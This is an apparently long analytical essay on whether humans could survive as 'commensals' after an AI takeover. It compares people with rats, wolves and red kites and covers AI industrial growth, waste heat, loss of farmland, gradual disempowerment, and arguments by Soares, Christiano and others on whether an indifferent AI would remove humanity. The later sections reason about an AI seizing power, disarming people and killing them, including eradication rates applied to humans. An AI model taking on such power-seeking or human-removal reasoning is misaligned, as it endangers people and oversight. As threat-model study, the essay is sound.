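German cockroaches evolved a different defence. Pest controllers used to mix insecticide with glucose, a sugar that cockroaches normally like. In some populations, glucose came to trigger the nerve cells in the mouthparts that detect bitter tastes, so the cockroaches refused the bait, and their offspring inherited the aversion. Manufacturers could use other sugars, but each new bait can select for insects that refuse it.

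Resistance to poison can spread when control leaves survivors to breed year after year, so cities tend to produce resistant rats. A successful island eradication kills every animal in a single campaign, which gives resistance no chance to spread. Fast-breeding animals such as rats and cockroaches can become resistant sooner, because several generations can pass in a year.

### Biology, geography and human will

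Geography explains most of why rats persist in cities but disappear from islands. Their biology is the same in both places, and people are about as hostile to them and often use the same poisons. The presence of people seems to matter less, since 82 per cent of eradication attempts on inhabited islands succeeded, according to Spatz and colleagues. But those islands had nothing like New York's mass of connected buildings and sewers, and a large city on an isolated island might be just as hard to clear.

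Biology mattered more for wolves and coyotes, which lived in many of the same parts of the United States. Ranchers and governments used bounties, traps and poison against both. By the 1960s, the only wolves left in the 48 contiguous states were in northern Minnesota and on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. Coyotes, however, spread over the twentieth century from the western half of the continent to the Atlantic coast and into many cities.

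Coyotes can breed before they are a year old, whereas wolves usually start at two or later, so coyote populations can recover from heavier losses. Coyotes also eat rodents, fruit and garbage, so they could live where people had killed off the deer, elk and bison that wolves depend on. Wolves in those places often turned to livestock, which gave ranchers more reason to kill them.

Creel and Rotella (2010), in *Meta-Analysis of Relationships*, found that wolf populations can withstand less hunting than many managers had believed. The usual view was that hunters could take 28 to 50 per cent of a population each year, because fewer wolves would then die of other causes. But in data from 21 North American populations, total deaths rose by at least the number people killed, and populations shrank at hunting rates well below the limits in government policy.

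This comparison does not isolate biology, because people treated the two animals differently. A wolf can kill a cow and a coyote seldom can, so it was worth spending more to kill each wolf. The disappearance of wolves also helped coyotes, since wolves kill them. But the US government still kills tens of thousands of coyotes a year without coming close to eradicating them, so a lack of effort cannot fully explain their survival.

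People can also decide not to finish a campaign even when they have the means. When the US Navy began shooting feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. As Bomford and O'Brien recount, the navy then had to restrict itself to non-lethal methods, which did not work. Other nuisance species have defenders who profit from them, such as the Australian businesses that export feral pig meat and would lose that trade if the pigs were eradicated. Public concern for other wildlife can also limit the methods. The traps that cleared muskrats from Britain in the 1930s caught about seven other animals, including otters and water voles, for every muskrat. Many people would not accept that today.

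The red kite is a good example of how human attitudes to a species can change. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Londoners tolerated this large bird of prey because it ate refuse and carrion in the streets. Parishes elsewhere treated kites as vermin and paid bounties for dead ones, and gamekeepers later shot, trapped and poisoned kites to protect game birds. By the end of the nineteenth century, only a few pairs were left in Britain, all in Wales.

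Kites mainly eat carrion and small animals, so the gamekeepers probably overestimated the harm the birds did. The kites' actual diet didn't protect them, because a host responds to the harm it believes a species causes. Besides changes in attitude, cleaner streets contributed to the decline by leaving less for kites to eat in London. Rats have survived greater hostility for longer, but kites are vulnerable because they usually lay only two or three eggs a year, nest in conspicuous places and readily eat poisoned carcasses.

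From 1989, conservationists released red kites in England and Scotland, starting with young birds from Sweden and Spain, where people had not wiped them out. Britain now has thousands of breeding pairs. Many live near villages and towns, and some people put out meat for them. The birds' biology had hardly changed since gamekeepers nearly wiped them out in Britain, but the law now protected them and most people were glad to have them back.

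## Whether a world rebuilt by AI would leave humans a place to live

Eric Schnurer, in an essay for *The Hedgehog Review*, writes that some species have turned humanity's arrival to their advantage. The hope that humans could do the same after an AI takeover rests on five premises:

1. AI systems remake much of the Earth for their own ends.
2. What they build or leave alone can still support human bodies.
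3. Humans can adapt to it fast enough.
4. AI systems gain too little from removing humans to bother, or are unable to do it.
5. All this stays true as AI technology changes.

If the first premise is false, people would go on living on much the same planet as before. If it is true, humans survive as commensals only if the other four are also true, so the argument can fail even when each premise looks likely. If those four were independent and each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. They are not in fact independent, since an AI industry that stopped growing early would make most of them more likely. The next section covers whether removing people would be worth the effort for AI systems.

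### How fast an AI industry could grow

Factories need workers, so the number of people limits how fast industry can grow today. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how quickly industry could copy itself if AI systems and robots could do all the work and its output went into more machines, factories and power stations. He based the estimate on US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

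He found that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. The current economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would add little to the cost, since a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

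The first doublings would take longer, because few such robots exist. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would then double about every two years.

These estimates assume that technology stays as it was in 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, from Binder's series, drops that assumption for energy. It starts from the time a power system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that took 60 megajoules to make and delivered 6 a day would replace that energy in ten days, and panels could not multiply much faster than that. Today's large solar installations take about a year, partly because manufacturers build panels to last for decades. Thin panels that lasted only one year could replace the energy used to make them in days. With the factories, power lines,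 batteries and delays included, such a system could double in ten days to a month.

That limit applies only to energy. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and might multiply more slowly. The design also uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that this work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because the calculations give the fastest growth the machinery allows, and people might spend the output on houses and hospitals rather than on more growth, or forbid the expansion.

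After an AI takeover, human choices would no longer slow the transformation of the world. Its pace would depend on the AI systems' goals. More energy and machinery would help with a very wide range of goals, which is a good reason to expect expansion. But a system whose only goal was to keep a few data centres running could stop expanding early. It therefore seems likely but not certain that AI systems would remake much of the Earth.

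### What machines need and what they discard

AI hardware needs electricity, cooling, metals, silicon and space, while humans need oxygen, clean water, food and a tolerable temperature. Oxygen is the least urgent concern. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg of it, and eight billion people use roughly 2.5 × 10¹² kg a year, so people could breathe for well over 100,000 years even if every plant died.

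Some organisms already benefit from the kind of equipment that AI systems use. Like facilities in many other industries, many data centres get rid of heat through cooling towers, which bring hot water into contact with air. *Diversity, biofilm formation and antimicrobial susceptibility of aerobic heterotrophic bacteria* describes these towers as ideal for microbes because warm water full of organic matter circulates through them. *The Microbiota of Evaporative Cooling Systems and the Impact of Rainwater* cites counts of up to ten million living bacteria per millilitre. Its own samples generally contained no *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, but other researchers have found it in these systems and traced outbreaks to them.

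Birds use the outside of data centers. Wild Goose Chasers' *Why Bird Control for Data Centers Is More Important Than Ever* lists large flat roofs, standing water and warm equipment as features that attract them. The company sells bird control, so it has a reason to exaggerate the problem, but the features are real, and gulls and pigeons nest on similar roofs elsewhere.

Operators try to keep animals away from the wiring. Roxtec, which sells seals for cable openings, cites a project called CyberSquirrel1 that counted incidents in which animals disrupted infrastructure between 2013 and 2019. Squirrels caused 1,252 incidents, birds 639 and rats 53. These figures cover infrastructure in general, and Roxtec, too, has a commercial interest in the problem.

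Animals can also live in structures that initially suited them even less. The University of Florida's *Alligators, Raccoons, and Bats Underfoot* reports raccoons raising young in storm sewers, wrens carrying nest material into them, and herons feeding at the outlets.

In all these cases the infrastructure provides shelter, warmth or water, but makes no food. Birds on a data centre roof feed elsewhere, and the bacteria live on organic matter that comes in with the air and water. Even Florida's manatees, which spend the winter in warm water from power stations, have to leave it to graze. A world with only machines would have no equivalent of the scraps that feed city rats.

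People could try to make food from electricity. An adult needs about 2,400 kilocalories a day, or a steady 116 watts. If crops under lamps turned 1 per cent of the electricity into edible energy, each person would need nearly 12 kilowatts, and a settlement of 10,000 people would need about 116 megawatts. That is more than a tenth of the electricity demand from computing at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest operating data centre in the United States. Electricity is also the main thing an AI host needs, so such a settlement would be taking from the host's own supply rather than living on what it discarded.

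Waste heat is easier to take without harming the host. It could warm homes and greenhouses in a cold place, but the plants would still need light.

Some waste harms people directly. Colossus 2 draws power from a gas plant about 1.5 km away, across the state line in Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure the plant's nitrogen oxides, which are toxic to breathe. Computers don't breathe, so an AI host would have little reason of its own to filter these gases out. But it might clean up corrosive gases, because they also damage electronics.

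### Heat and land

The host's energy supply could affect people far more than its buildings do. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or trillion watts. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts growth of 1.3 per cent at 8 exajoules, which implies nearly the same total.

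Almost all of this energy ends up as heat. That heat is trivial today compared with the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which averages about 238 watts per square metre of its surface, or roughly 121,000 TW in total. But energy use would need to double from 19 TW only a little over nine times to reach a tenth of that total.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the resulting warming. A planet at a steady temperature must radiate as much energy as it takes in, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If technology adds heat equal to a fraction q of the absorbed sunlight, the temperature rises from T to

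T × (1 + q)^(1/4)

The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15 °C). With q = 0.1, it would rise by 6.9 °C, to 288 × 1.1^(1/4), or about 294.9 kelvin. The Earth radiates to space at an average temperature of 255 kelvin, and using that figure instead gives a rise of 6.1 °C.

Both figures leave out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations for industrial regions, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so it probably underestimates the warming.

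Solar panels cause less heating, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. By the same paper's formula, perfectly black and efficient panels would heat the planet 30 per cent as much as the same power from fuel or nuclear reactors. Real panels waste much of the light they absorb, so the reduction would be smaller.

Solar panels take up much more land than the data centres they power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* estimates that covering all the world's land with panels would yield about 6,000 TW, or about 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, a data centre that used 1 gigawatt would need around 25 km² of panels. By comparison, Parry (2026), in *America's AI Boom Impact on Golf Courses, Green Spaces and Animal Habitats*, describes a Pennsylvania golf course that closed to make way for a data centre project reportedly worth more than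 $10 billion, and the whole site covers less than 1 km². *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) counts electricity supply as a separate, indirect use of land, which is large for renewable power.

The table shows the two extremes, in which all the energy comes either from fuel and reactors or from panels on land.

| Doublings from today | Total power | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming with fuel or reactors, before feedbacks | Land covered with panels |
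|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 TW | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 0.3% |
| 5 | 610 TW | 0.5% | 0.4 °C | 10% |
| 7 | 2,400 TW | 2% | 1.4 °C | 41% |
| 8 | 4,900 TW | 4% | 2.8 °C | 81% |
| 9 | 9,700 TW | 8% | 5.6 °C | More than all of it |
| 10 | 19,500 TW | 16% | 10.9 °C | More than all of it |

The warming column counts only direct heat. If the industry burned fossil fuels, carbon dioxide would add much more.

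Energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. At that rate, it would take about 41 years to double and about 370 years to double nine times. On Binder's figures, the first doubling would take four years, the second two, and each of the rest one or two, so nine doublings would take 13 to 20 years.

Balbi and Lingam cite models in which rapid warming of about 6 °C caused a global collapse of biodiversity, because species that lose their prey or pollinators die out too. They also cite an estimate that 12 °C of warming would make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. One more doubling would take the planet from about 6 °C of warming to nearly 12 °C. Even then, some regions would probably stay cool enough for humans to live in, so waste heat at this level would not by itself kill everyone.

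Losing land to solar panels could be worse than the heat, because crops and panels both need sunlight. The places least worth covering with panels are dark, steep or very cold, and most of them are also poor farmland. People could grow crops between widely spaced panels, but a host that wanted as much power as possible would leave no gaps. Fish might feed some coastal communities if the host left the sea alone, but it might build panels there too. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, to nearly half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs, which is far more than falls on land.

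A host might also have its own reason to keep the planet cool, since computers have to shed heat. But machines can run at temperatures that people cannot survive, and some designs run their radiators hot because a hot surface sheds more heat per square metre. A host could also make the Earth too cold for people. The theoretical minimum energy for an ordinary computing operation falls with temperature, so it might benefit from cold surroundings.

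Whether people could live in what AI systems built would therefore depend mostly on when the systems stopped expanding on Earth. After five doublings, people would still have about 90 per cent of the land and a climate close to today's. After nine, they would have either very little land or a severely overheated planet, unless much of the energy came from space or the sea. No known physical limit would stop growth at a point that suited people.

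### Whether people could adapt in time

People have lived by hunting seals in the Arctic, herding goats in deserts and growing potatoes high in the Andes, all with nearly the same bodies. They adapted by inventing tools and teaching one another, which works far faster than genetic change. No animal is more flexible than humans, and flexible species tend to do well in cities.

In each of those places, though, something edible already lived or would grow. Culture let people get different foods, but it did not remove their need to eat, and it cannot change the limits of the body. People cool themselves by sweating, but sweat stops evaporating when the air is hot and humid enough. If those conditions last for hours, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water will die.

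Technology can get around some of these limits. Submarine crews breathe air that machines clean, and people in hot countries live in air-conditioned buildings. But a submarine crew relies on shipyards, mines and power stations ashore, and the more hostile the environment, the more industry people need to survive in it. Survivors with enough industry to build sealed farms would no longer be commensals, because they would compete with the host for energy and metals. They might also look like a threat.

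The speed of change is a further problem. Farmers learn from each harvest, and most get only one or two a year. If the AI industry doubled yearly, a farmer with one harvest a year would get only nine between a world much like today's and one using 500 times as much energy. People could also reasonably think they had plenty of land until shortly before it ran out. If panels doubled in area each year until they covered everything, seven-eighths of the land would still be bare three years before the end, and half would be bare one year before.

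*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI systems could produce new harmful ideas and practices faster than societies learn to recognise and resist them. The paper discusses propaganda and ideology, but skills that parents teach their children, such as farming, also adapt too slowly when conditions change within a few years.

If growth stopped early or took centuries, people would probably be ingenious enough to adapt. If it took one or two decades, some might still adapt, provided they had kept fertile land and knew how to farm it without fuel, fertiliser or spare parts from the old economy. Few people today could farm this way, and they would have little time to teach the rest.

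### Survivors in remote places

Some people think that at least a few humans would survive almost any catastrophe. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who wrote that the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 humans was perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction by AI. Large populations live in remote and harsh places that a nuclear or biological attack might not reach. AI systems might leave these people alone, since they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation.

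This is a good argument against the claim that a takeover must kill everyone at once. A war or an engineered plague does most of its harm over a limited time, and people far enough away can wait it out.

The website replies that an expanding industry, unlike a war, keeps growing until it runs short of matter or energy. By then, without ever looking for survivors, the AI systems could have covered the Earth's surface, heated or chilled the planet, or taken it apart for materials.

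Remoteness also protects people less from machines than from other people. Many places are remote because they are too dry, cold or high for large human populations, but robots would not need farms or schools. Deserts are excellent places for solar panels, and cold regions are good for cooling computers. A change in Earth's average temperature would also affect people in even the most remote places.

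The reply relies on strong assumptions, most of which the website states openly. The AI systems must succeed completely, care nothing about people, and keep expanding on Earth. If they hit a limit after a few doublings, or moved most of their growth elsewhere, remote groups could survive for a long time. The remote-survivors argument is therefore convincing about the first months after a takeover but much weaker about the following decades.

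### A slower route to the same place

AI systems could come to dominate the planet without seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines take over more of these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. Each step could be profitable or popular, so people might never have a clear moment to refuse.

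Their paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials and because markets stop supplying goods that only humans want. The paper compares people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which do not understand or influence the systems that feed and house them. But farmers feed cattle because people buy beef, and absolutely disempowered people might have nothing to offer in return.

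*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario called "unintentional omnicide", in which nearly everyone dies although nobody set out to kill humanity. Robots become common from 2027, gain legal rights in more and more countries, and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon do almost all valuable work and buy most of what the economy produces. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines also increases in some places. People protest, but they are a minority without economic power, and most of them eventually starve.

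The scenario is meant to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and its dates are not forecasts. Machines deliberately kill violent protesters as pests, but most of the deaths come from the loss of farming, which does not require the machines to be hostile.

Prices illustrate that mechanism. Suppose a hectare of solar panels produces 700 megawatt-hours a year and electricity sells for $30 per megawatt-hour. The hectare earns $21,000 a year before costs, compared with $1,600 for a hectare of wheat that yields eight tonnes at $200 a tonne. Panels already bring in more than many crops, yet farming continues because demand for electricity is limited, power lines are scarce and panels need little land compared with all farmland. An AI industry that doubled every year or two could remove the limit on demand, and panels could then need a large share of farmland.

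Food would become expensive long before it ran out, which would give people a strong reason to act. Governments already restrict building on farmland, and landowners can refuse to sell. In the scenario, these defences fail because people lose most of their political power before the food runs short. Binder points out that rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their citizens, and that full automation could put every state in the same position. Even so, electorates seem very unlikely to watch farmland disappear for several years without using what power they still had.

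A slow route would give people more time to learn and several chances to change course, and they might keep property and legal rights. Relative disempowerment could be far more comfortable than life as a commensal. But the slow route can end with the same heat and shortage of land as a sudden takeover, because these depend on the size of the industry, not on how its owners came to power.

### When the host's technology changes

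Sparrows lost their grain when motor vehicles replaced horses, and an AI host could change its technology much more often than people do. The solar panels described in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* would last about a year. People who learned to live among them, perhaps by collecting rainwater from their edges, could lose whatever they depended on each year if the replacement panels had a new design.

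Some people hope that AI systems will keep needing humans and so have a reason to keep them alive. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a mutualism between humans and AI systems would not last. Humans have leverage over AI systems because they supply things the systems need and can impose losses on them in a conflict. As AI systems become more capable, humans lose both kinds of leverage. The relationship would then survive only if the systems remained aligned with human interests and people could reliably punish any that did not.

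*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the same problem mathematically. In the model, AI systems of one family share software and equipment, so a single fault can affect them all. Humans help restore them afterwards and may favour those that have been useful. Helping people therefore works like insurance, and natural selection can favour AI systems that do it, even though it slows their growth in normal times.

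In the model, the human population never falls to zero if the AI systems cannot repair themselves. When people become scarce, faults destroy more of the AI systems, which reduces the harm to people and allows their numbers to recover. This protection disappears if AI systems can repair themselves and multiply fast enough without help. The human population can then decline towards zero, and as it does, AI systems have even less reason to help people.

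In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with partial self-repair, AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth. The simulations had the same starting conditions and differed only in the timing of faults, so chance can decide the outcome in the model. The percentage has no value as a forecast, because Lo and Zhao chose the inputs to illustrate how the model works.

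Commensals do not need their host to need them, so the argument about humans as commensals survives the loss of this protection. The model can still show what it would require. Let g be the rate at which the human population would grow without AI systems, and let E measure how strongly AI activity affects people. A share f of that activity helps people, with benefit b, and the rest harms them, with harm h. Human growth is then

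g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × h]

AI systems that pursued only their own ends would do nothing to help people, so f would be zero and the human growth rate would be g − E × h. People survive if g is larger than E × h. If the population would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a generation and side effects reduce that rate by 15 percentage points, it still grows by 5 per cent. If side effects reduce the rate by 30 points, the population shrinks by 10 per cent a generation and eventually disappears.

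The strength of AI activity, E, rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. In one version of the model, E levels off, and people could survive if it levels off at a low enough value. In another, E rises without limit, and no birth rate is high enough for people to survive. Heat and the loss of land behave like the second version as long as the industry keeps expanding on Earth. Humans also breed slowly, so g cannot be very large.

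The harm might level off if the industry grew somewhere else. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) reports that companies are proposing orbital data centres and small tests have begun. Satellites in a suitable orbit would have almost continuous sunlight and need no land or river water. If most computing moved to space, people might keep much of the Earth. However, anyone who had come to depend on heat or electricity from data centres on the ground would lose it, as St Kilda's house mice lost the village they depended on.

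Growth in space could still affect them eventually. Enough solar collectors between the Earth and the Sun would block some of the light that crops need. Under Balbi and Lingam's formula, losing a tenth of its sunlight would cool the Earth by about 7.5 °C, not counting climate feedbacks.

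## Whether AI would treat humans as a nuisance and could remove them

Even if people could live on what an AI industry left them, the fourth premise would also have to hold, which is that AI systems would either gain too little from removing humans to bother or be unable to do it. Sparrows survive in a warehouse roof because clearing them out isn't worth the trouble, while city rats survive despite people's efforts to get rid of them.

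### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez's entry in the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. Brennan-Marquez uses examples from nature to argue that when species or groups with conflicting aims meet, they nearly always settle into a relation that both sides survive.

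One such relation is mutualism, in which both sides gain. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Another is avoidance. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but it is easier for people to swim somewhere else than to fight the jellyfish. The most common relation, in Brennan-Marquez's view, is indifference, as with people and most plankton.

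Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species whose habitat people wanted for something else. But Brennan-Marquez considers such catastrophes a small, even negligible, share of all relations between species, and sees no reason to expect that share to differ between AI and humans.

That count has the same bias as a walk through city streets, because it includes only the survivors. A list of the species that people live alongside today leaves out the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand that Polynesian settlers hunted to extinction within about two centuries of arriving. It also includes many species that people have hardly affected. People have built nothing on most of the open ocean, so the survival of plankton is little evidence of what happens to a species when a stronger one rebuilds its habitat. Cities are a closer comparison,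 and most bird species are less common in them than in nearby wild habitat.

Brennan-Marquez also argues that greater capability does not by itself make an AI more likely to kill people, because an AI that could easily kill them could also easily avoid them or cooperate with them. If divers had a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish, they might still use it only on the few they met.

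The relative difficulty of the options matters more than raw power, but the mix of outcomes would not necessarily stay the same as power grows. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, warns against a similar mistake. Someone who cannot predict a lottery draw should not conclude that a ticket has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The human record also suggests that power does change the mix. People with ploughs and dams have displaced far more species than people with spears could, mostly because they could use more of the land, and avoiding a species, however easy that becomes, leaves it in possession of its land.

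### What humans could offer an AI host

Bees are fairly safe as long as nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate crops. Horses lost that kind of protection when motor vehicles arrived. MIRI points out that people did not go on trading with horses, but turned the surplus ones into glue. The switch to motor vehicles also deprived town sparrows of the grain that horses spilled, but it was much worse for the horses.

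Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI expect the same for humans. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. A person and an AI together play better chess than the person alone, but worse than the AI alone.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives an exact condition for when exchange would be good for both sides, assuming that the AI places no value on people and that a breakdown would cost it nothing except their help. Let θ (theta) be the share of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. Let x be the share of all resources that people must receive, both to be as well off as they were before AI and to keep supplying that help. Giving people this share costs the AI x of its output,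 and doing without them costs it 1 − θ. Both sides can therefore gain only if

x < 1 − θ

If people need a quarter of the resources, exchange works only while the AI would produce less than 75 per cent of its full output without them. Once it can produce its full output alone (θ = 1), it has nothing to gain from exchange. People would then have to rely on threats, which would be enough only if a conflict would reduce the AI's output by more than a quarter.

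The condition does not include the AI's raw capability, and this supports Brennan-Marquez up to a point. But more capable AI systems would probably need less help, so θ would rise. The condition also requires more than survival. People could stay alive on much less than they have now, so a little useful work might cover what they need to survive even if it could not cover their present comforts.

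People may not be safe even while AI systems depend on them. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can encourage AI systems to be helpful by repairing the helpful ones first after a fault. If everyone benefits equally from this, each person does better by leaving the effort to others. Then nobody rewards helpful systems, and the human population can decline to zero even though the AI systems still need people.

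Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. He imagines a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about people and wants zinc that they own, which it can buy or steal. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by letting it go, the AI is better off buying the zinc.

Thompson then removes these protections one at a time. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less from them. If they cannot leave, a patient AI takes only part of what they produce, because ruined people would produce nothing the next year. A secure ruler taxes subjects instead of looting them for the same reason. If the AI has no long-term interest in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays them in advance. The worst outcome therefore requires a short-sighted AI that people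 can neither punish nor escape.

Once people can no longer punish the AI, all these protections depend on its wanting something that people produce and that it cannot get more easily without them. Minerals such as zinc do not meet this condition, because the AI could mine them without their owners. The argument therefore applies best to the first years after a takeover, when AI systems might still need human workers, and would weaken as robots replaced them.

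Katja Grace (2023), the researcher who founded AI Impacts, questions the popular argument that AI would not trade with humans, just as people don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, whereas human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job to them. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply.

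Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. Even then, communication could help people, because a creature with no useful skills can still agree to move. Householders poison ants in their kitchens partly because they can't ask the ants to leave. An AI host could tell people which land it was about to use. If they moved, they would interfere less with its plans, and it would have less to gain by killing them. This gives people an advantage over rats, but only if they have somewhere else to live.

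### Whether killing becomes more expensive as it goes on

According to Brennan-Marquez, the effort and losses involved in each further step toward destroying an opponent tend to rise exponentially until the opponent is gone, because the survivors adapt and fight back. The stronger side should therefore usually stop early.

Hunters on Raoul Island saw costs rise in this way, but most steeply when almost all the goats were already dead. If a campaign against eight billion people stopped when 99 per cent were gone, 80 million would remain. Rising costs are therefore a reason to expect some people to survive, but a much weaker reason to expect most people to. Brennan-Marquez classes people's treatment of mosquitoes as avoidance because mosquitoes as a group are in no danger, although people kill vast numbers of them.

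Removing the last animals also need not cost more than removing the first if one operation covers the whole area. Helicopters that drop poisoned bait across an island fly the same route whether it holds a hundred rats or ten thousand. Poison has cleared rats from most of the islands where people have tried it. The hunted goats had years to learn from each cull, but a single, sudden campaign gives survivors little chance to adapt.

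Brennan-Marquez's argument about human resistance is stronger. Small, desperate groups of people have often done great damage to much stronger enemies, which rats cannot do. The risk of such damage could deter an AI only slightly stronger than its opponents. It would matter less after a takeover as defined here, because the AI systems would already hold effectively all power.

### Why humans might be worth removing

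In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and much of his argument concerns resources. Such an AI could burn the living world for fuel, or surround the Sun with collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. It would stop trading with people once it could turn their matter into a better trading partner.

Soares adds that people who had just built one superintelligence could, unlike rats, build another with different goals, and the second might be strong enough to threaten the first. He thinks that killing people would be easier than watching all of them forever, or making every machine safe from an unknown rival. MIRI likewise expects that an AI would eliminate all its rivals if it had an easy way to do so.

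In the formula for the economic injury level, L is the loss that each animal causes. A rat eats roughly 30 grams of food a day, so its L is small and predictable. A human population with computers might cause no loss for years and then deprive the host of a large part of what it controlled. Suppose people had a one-in-a-million chance each year of building a rival that took a tenth of the host's resources. The expected loss would be a ten-millionth of those resources a year, but that could still exceed the resources needed to remove people, particularly for a host that counted losses far into the future.

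Human industry would threaten an AI more than human bodies would. Advanced computer chips require factories that cost billions of dollars and suppliers in many countries. If an AI seized the factories and data centres, the people left on farms could not build a rival for generations. Disarming people would then remove most of the threat. The AI would still have to watch them, because they might rebuild eventually. But a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that even several superintelligent police for each person would use few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

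This weakens Soares's argument but doesn't restore the comparison with rats. Guards would use some resources, however few, and a host with no reason to keep people would have no reason to spend resources on guards. It would choose whichever of guarding and killing used less.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, raised a different objection in the comments under Soares's essay. He thought a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, not the 99 per cent he associated with Soares's view. He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion, but probably by about a month. Even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make humans almost harmless using less than a trillionth of its resources.

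When the stakes are this low, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would matter more than the material gain from killing people. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people spend much more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He finds it hard to be confident that an AI would have no comparable preference about the species that built it.

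Christiano therefore expects deaths to come mainly from other causes. He thinks the most likely is a conflict between AI systems, in which a few days' delay could make one side lose a large share of everything, so neither could risk slowing down to be careful with people. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people to win or keep power, or an AI might have a goal that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth specifically into a data centre. He considers death through pure indifference possible but less likely than any of these.

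Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals. He stressed that his essay was only about an entirely indifferent AI.

Both men think people would probably fare badly under an AI that was purely indifferent to them. They disagree mainly about how likely such indifference is and what difference slight care would make. For humans to live as rats do, they would have to fare better under indifference than both men expect, because rats' hosts are at best indifferent to them.

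### The conditions for eradication applied to humans

People could also survive if AI systems wanted to remove them but could not. To eradicate a species, a host must remove individuals faster than the population replaces them, keep others from arriving, and put every individual that can breed at risk of removal.

Humans do badly on the first condition. The world's population grows by less than 1 per cent a year, and even a fast-growing human population grows by only about 3 per cent. By the formula p = 1 − 1/λ, a population growing at 3 per cent a year (λ = 1.03) starts to shrink once more than about 2.9 per cent of it is removed each year, compared with 97 per cent for house mice.

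Removing slightly more than that would be very slow. The table shows how long it would take to reduce eight billion people to one, if the surviving population kept growing by 3 per cent a year and the survivors remained equally easy to find.

| Share removed each year | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1,050 years |
| 50% | About 34 years |
| 90% | About 10 years |

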